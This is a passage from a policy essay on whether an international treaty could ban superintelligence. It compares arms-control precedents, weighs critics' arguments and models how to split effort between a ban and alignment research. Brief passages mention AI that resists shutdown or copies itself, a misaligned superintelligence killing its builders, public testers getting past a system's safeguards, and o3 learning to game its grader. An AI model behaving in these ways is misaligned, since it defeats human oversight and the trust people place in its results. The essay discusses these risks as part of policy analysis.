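The most important difference is the expected benefit. Scharre and Lamberth illustrate this by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but the governments that have them keep them because these weapons can decide a war. Most governments have given up gas, which has real but smaller advantages. For example, it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. A government that expects to control a superintelligence will value it more like a nuclear weapon than like gas.

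Civilian uses are another obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and suggest that an agreement to use no AI in war would resemble a nineteenth-century agreement to do without industry. Governments did ban a few industrial products, including exploding bullets, and a ban on superintelligence would also target one product of a much broader technology. But developers would build superintelligence by improving systems that people already use. Scher (2025), who helped draft MIRI's treaty, contrasts this with nuclear technology in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A power station is clearly different from a warhead, whereas the same improvements make an AI system both more useful and more dangerous.

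Governments banned blinding lasers and cloning even though neither had visible victims, so the lack of visible victims of superintelligence matters less than it may seem. But without such victims, campaigners cannot simply repeat the landmine campaign.

Superintelligence is easier to ban in one practical respect than the landmines covered by the Ottawa Convention, because very few factories can make the chips. Scher estimates that the processors in advanced AI chips all come from about three sites. A data centre with 50,000 H100 chips uses as much electricity as a town, since each chip draws roughly as much as a home. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises proposals by Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that companies could declare to inspectors.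 Scher admits, however, that a ban on research would be hard to verify. It would be harder still if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors could no longer monitor a small number of human experts.

A misaligned superintelligence would also kill the people who built it. Scher lists this among the ways it differs from nuclear weapons, which give their owners an advantage over their enemies. The shared danger removes the usual reason for cheating on a ban, but only for governments that expect the system to be misaligned. A government whose scientists say they have solved alignment will expect to gain enormously from cheating, and as alignment research progresses, more governments may hear this from their scientists.

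### When one violation may be enough

Premise 5 sets a much higher standard than the earlier bans had to meet. When a member of the Ottawa Convention lays mines, people suffer, but the treaty goes on protecting people elsewhere. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Suppose, for illustration, that under a treaty there was a 2% chance each year of somebody secretly building one. The chance of it happening within 20 years would be about 33%. To keep that risk to 1%, governments would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 2,000.

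A developer could break the treaty without building a superintelligence, however. Training a model slightly above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would probably produce something like the models companies were selling in 2025. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and a low limit is like stopping well short of where the edge might be. Inspectors would then have some time to catch a violator, but nobody knows how much, and it would shrink as training methods improved.

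A ban that eventually failed could still be valuable. If it lasted ten years, and researchers solved alignment in the ninth, its collapse would do much less harm. A ban has to be almost perfect only if it is meant to last forever, or if nobody uses the delay.

### What the nuclear, chemical, biological and ozone treaties add

Supporters of a superintelligence ban often prefer to cite treaties about dangers to whole populations. Scher uses them to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns his audience not to conclude that it would be easy to do again.

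The nuclear treaties show that hostile powers can limit something they value highly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes this largely to fear. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more, and governments took the danger seriously enough to give international inspectors unprecedented access to their nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also let countries have nuclear power in return for giving up the weapons. A superintelligence treaty could similarly let countries keep using existing AI.

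But the NPT allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop anyone from having it. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer model because they needed only two parties, but they have not lasted. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. New START, which capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, has expired, and Russia had already suspended its participation.

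The Chemical Weapons Convention adds inspections of a large civilian industry. It restricts what chemical companies may do with dangerous ingredients while letting them keep using those ingredients for ordinary purposes, and an AI treaty would have to treat data centres in roughly the same way. Fear of retaliation in kind also helps stop governments from using gas. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Syria's government gassed its own people, who could not retaliate. The same fear would not restrain a government that expected a superintelligence to make it unbeatable.

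The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties and bans development, as a superintelligence treaty would need to, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept a large weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin later admitted. The Soviet case is the best warning against relying on trust when a ban covers work that people can hide. A superintelligence ban would be easier to check in one respect, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory.

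The ozone treaties are most useful as an example of procedure. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments committed mainly to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. No party has left either agreement. Finke suggests reversing the order for AI, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Governments would restrict training first and work out later when to relax the limits.

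The economic comparison is less encouraging. Scher notes that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of the protocol, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is the size of a market and the other is the value of a company's shares. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC industry was. CFC manufacturers also had other chemicals to sell, but an AI company that gave up superintelligence would have no equivalent product.

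### The public case for a ban and its critics

*The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by former British defence secretary Des Browne for the British defence institute RUSI, bases its case on experience with nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Browne argues that AI scientists can offer no such reassurance and say that no technical means of control is in sight. A nuclear weapon also cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition, because he thinks no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control.

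The comparison with 1945 is a good argument about the burden of proof, but it does not establish that the risk is high. Physicists could do the calculation because they understood the reaction, whereas AI researchers do not understand their systems well enough to calculate the risk. When the possible harm is extinction, that ignorance may be reason enough to wait.

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published by the magazine Persuasion, that solving alignment would not be enough, because another company or country could still rush ahead without using the solution. This is a strong argument for binding rules, since it would apply even if alignment research succeeded. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also urges governments to act while the necessary hardware is still large enough to monitor.

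Miotti's appeal to the nuclear record is weaker because nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though nobody has used one in war since 1945. Deterrence can keep countries from using weapons they already have, but a ban on superintelligence would have to keep anyone from building it.

*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published in the online magazine Mindplex, takes the opposite view. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but the companies carried on. The article predicts that profit and military rivalry will defeat any new petition. It argues that a Western ban would leave superintelligence to China, rogue states and criminals, and that the only defence against a bad superintelligence is a good one.

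The prediction about China is a serious objection to a ban by Western countries alone, which is why MIRI's treaty starts with both the United States and China. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI between them. Criminals are a smaller worry as long as training the best models takes thousands of expensive chips. Nobody can build the good superintelligence that Mindplex wants without solving alignment first, so its plan gives no reason to put less effort into alignment.

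Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared a ban on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920, before anybody had built one. Nobody could have known then how jets would fail, and engineers later made them safe partly by studying accidents. The comparison is a good argument against a permanent ban written around today's methods, which may have little in common with whatever produces a superintelligence. It is a weaker answer to the fear of extinction, because engineers could try again after any jet crash. Superintelligence may also be closer than jets were in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, whereas in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted.

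### Whether alignment research and a ban compete

A conditional ban needs alignment research to show when governments can safely lift it, which undercuts premise 6's assumption that alignment and prohibition compete. MIRI's treaty could make exceptions for safety evaluations, and its conditions for lifting the restrictions depend on alignment research. Those conditions could never be met if every alignment researcher became a campaigner.

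Writing those conditions is difficult. Finke reviewed comparable agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Test results could also mislead governments. In one example Finke gives, hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

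Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments cannot agree on the conditions, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. MIRI's agreement would continue until both the United States and China agree to relax it, which shifts the pressure from those who want to keep the ban to those who want to lift it. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades will prefer MIRI's version.

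The cloning bans show that governments can prohibit a technology while research into making it safe continues. Governments stopped doctors from starting pregnancies with cloned embryos but let scientists continue to clone animals, and experiments on monkeys provide the evidence that the procedure is still unsafe. The parallel with AI is imperfect. A monkey is a fairly close stand-in for a human patient, but a halt to AI progress would leave alignment researchers studying models much weaker than a superintelligence. Some alignment research also improves capabilities. Training on human feedback began as alignment research and made chatbots far more useful, and a strict treaty might have to forbid similar work.

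AI Futures Project would combine alignment and prohibition. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the project's Plan A as an arms control deal that would give the United States and China time to become confident that their systems are safe. The two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause in 2035, when AI matched top human experts. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and under the plan development would resume in 2040.

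*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to think alignment work can help such a deal survive. In its economic model, one country is six months behind the other and would at first need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project goes faster the later it starts, and one begun after 24 months would take less than six months. With less time to detect cheating, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter it, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. If they also commit to equal, verified safety research, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both, so cooperation can last 25.5 months.

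These dates depend on illustrative inputs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. Even the longer period is less than half of Plan A's five-year pause. A treaty that stopped computing power from growing would remove the cause of the deadline but cost the chip industry far more.

Safety research also affects whether threats are credible. A country that catches its rival cheating can threaten to restart its own programme, but if a race would almost certainly be fatal, it might prefer to do nothing, and the rival would know this. In a version of Gan's model where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. But Gan assumes that the shared research makes only cooperation safer. A country that cheated would keep much of what it had learned, so cheating would become safer too, and the real gain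 is probably smaller than in the model.

However, promises of alignment may weaken the political case for a ban, because AI companies can point to their alignment teams when governments ask why they should be allowed to continue. The history of landmines partly supports this concern. The promise that mines would self-destruct helped to justify the 1996 protocol, and the United States still uses it to justify its own mines. But the promise delayed the Ottawa Convention by little more than a year, if at all.

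Research into self-destructing mines also helped the campaigners. The ICRC could argue against these mines because Blagden had studied how they would fail in use. Alignment researchers provide similar evidence when they show that training taught o3 to aim for a high score from its grader. Moving those researchers into campaigning would deprive the case for a ban of some of its best evidence. The fear that alignment research hinders a ban is more reasonable when the research improves a model's test scores without finding out whether the model is safe.

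The effort for a ban also need not all come from alignment. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a leading company working at full speed puts half its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety. Gan stresses that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. Using a similar model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that moving computing power to safety from capability research reduces danger by 22% to 28% more than moving the same amount from customers. If these assumptions are roughly right, alignment is the smallest source of effort for a prohibition campaign.

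### Dividing the effort

A small model can show what the best division depends on. All its numbers are invented. Let *b* be the share of effort that goes to prohibition, which leaves 1 − *b* for alignment. If prohibition received everything, a temporary ban would hold long enough to be useful with probability *H*. If alignment received everything, researchers would solve it in time with probability *A₀* without a ban and *A₁* with the extra time. Each strategy has diminishing returns, so a quarter of the effort gives half the chance. Success means that researchers solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence:

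Chance of success = *H*√*b* × *A₁*√(1 − *b*) + (1 − *H*√*b*) × *A₀*√(1 − *b*)

If *H* = 40%, *A₀* = 20% and *A₁* = 60%, the best share of effort to put into prohibition is 21%. With that split, the ban has an 18% chance of holding, and researchers have a 53% chance of solving alignment if it holds and an 18% chance if it does not. The overall chance of success is 24%, compared with 20% if all the effort goes to alignment. If all the effort goes to prohibition, the chance is zero, because the ban eventually ends and nobody has solved alignment in the meantime.

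| Invented assumptions | *H* | *A₀* | *A₁* | Best share for prohibition | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 20% | 60% | 21% | 24% |
| Ban easier to achieve | 80% | 20% | 60% | 32% | 31% |
| Ban harder to achieve | 10% | 20% | 60% | 3% | 20% |
| Alignment very unlikely without extra time | 40% | 5% | 60% | 43% | 15% |
| Alignment fairly likely without extra time | 40% | 50% | 60% | 1% | 50% |
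| Alignment very unlikely even with extra time | 40% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Permanent ban | 40% | 20% | Not needed | 90% | 42% |
| Permanent ban, harder to achieve | 10% | 20% | Not needed | 15% | 22% |

In the last two rows the ban is permanent, so success means either that the ban holds or that, if it doesn't, researchers solve alignment anyway. The formula becomes *H*√*b* + (1 − *H*√*b*) × *A₀*√(1 − *b*).

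A temporary ban deserves a large share of effort when alignment researchers would probably fail without more time and probably succeed with it. Greater pessimism about alignment can weaken this case, because if researchers would probably fail even with more time, a temporary ban only postpones the failure, and its best share falls to 10%. With these diminishing returns, a temporary ban never deserves more than half the effort, however easy it is to achieve.

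The answer is very different for a permanent ban, because it can succeed without alignment. This may explain some of the disagreement between people who seem equally worried. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible and a permanent ban is feasible should want most of the effort to move to prohibition. But a permanent ban is surely harder to sustain than a temporary one, and if its chance of success is only 10%, the best share of effort for prohibition is 15%.

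The model can also include the fear that alignment research undermines a ban. Suppose that putting all the effort into alignment would halve the ban's chance, and that smaller shares would reduce it proportionally less. In the starting case, the best share of effort for prohibition falls slightly, from 21% to 18%, and the chance of success falls to 22%. The best share falls because prohibition has become less effective, while alignment is still necessary. If alignment research instead strengthens the ban by the same proportion, as Gan's work suggests it might, the best share is 22% and the chance of success is 27%. Including the fear raises prohibition's best share only if the ban is permanent, in which case the share rises from 90% to 97%.

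The model leaves out the benefits that people would lose during a ban, which makes prohibition look better than it should. It also assumes that effort can move freely between alignment and prohibition, though a good machine-learning researcher may be a poor diplomat. Money is easier to move than people, so the result applies better to funders than to individual researchers. Under the starting assumptions, a funder who gives prohibition less than 21% of the money should give it more, and one who gives it half is giving too much.
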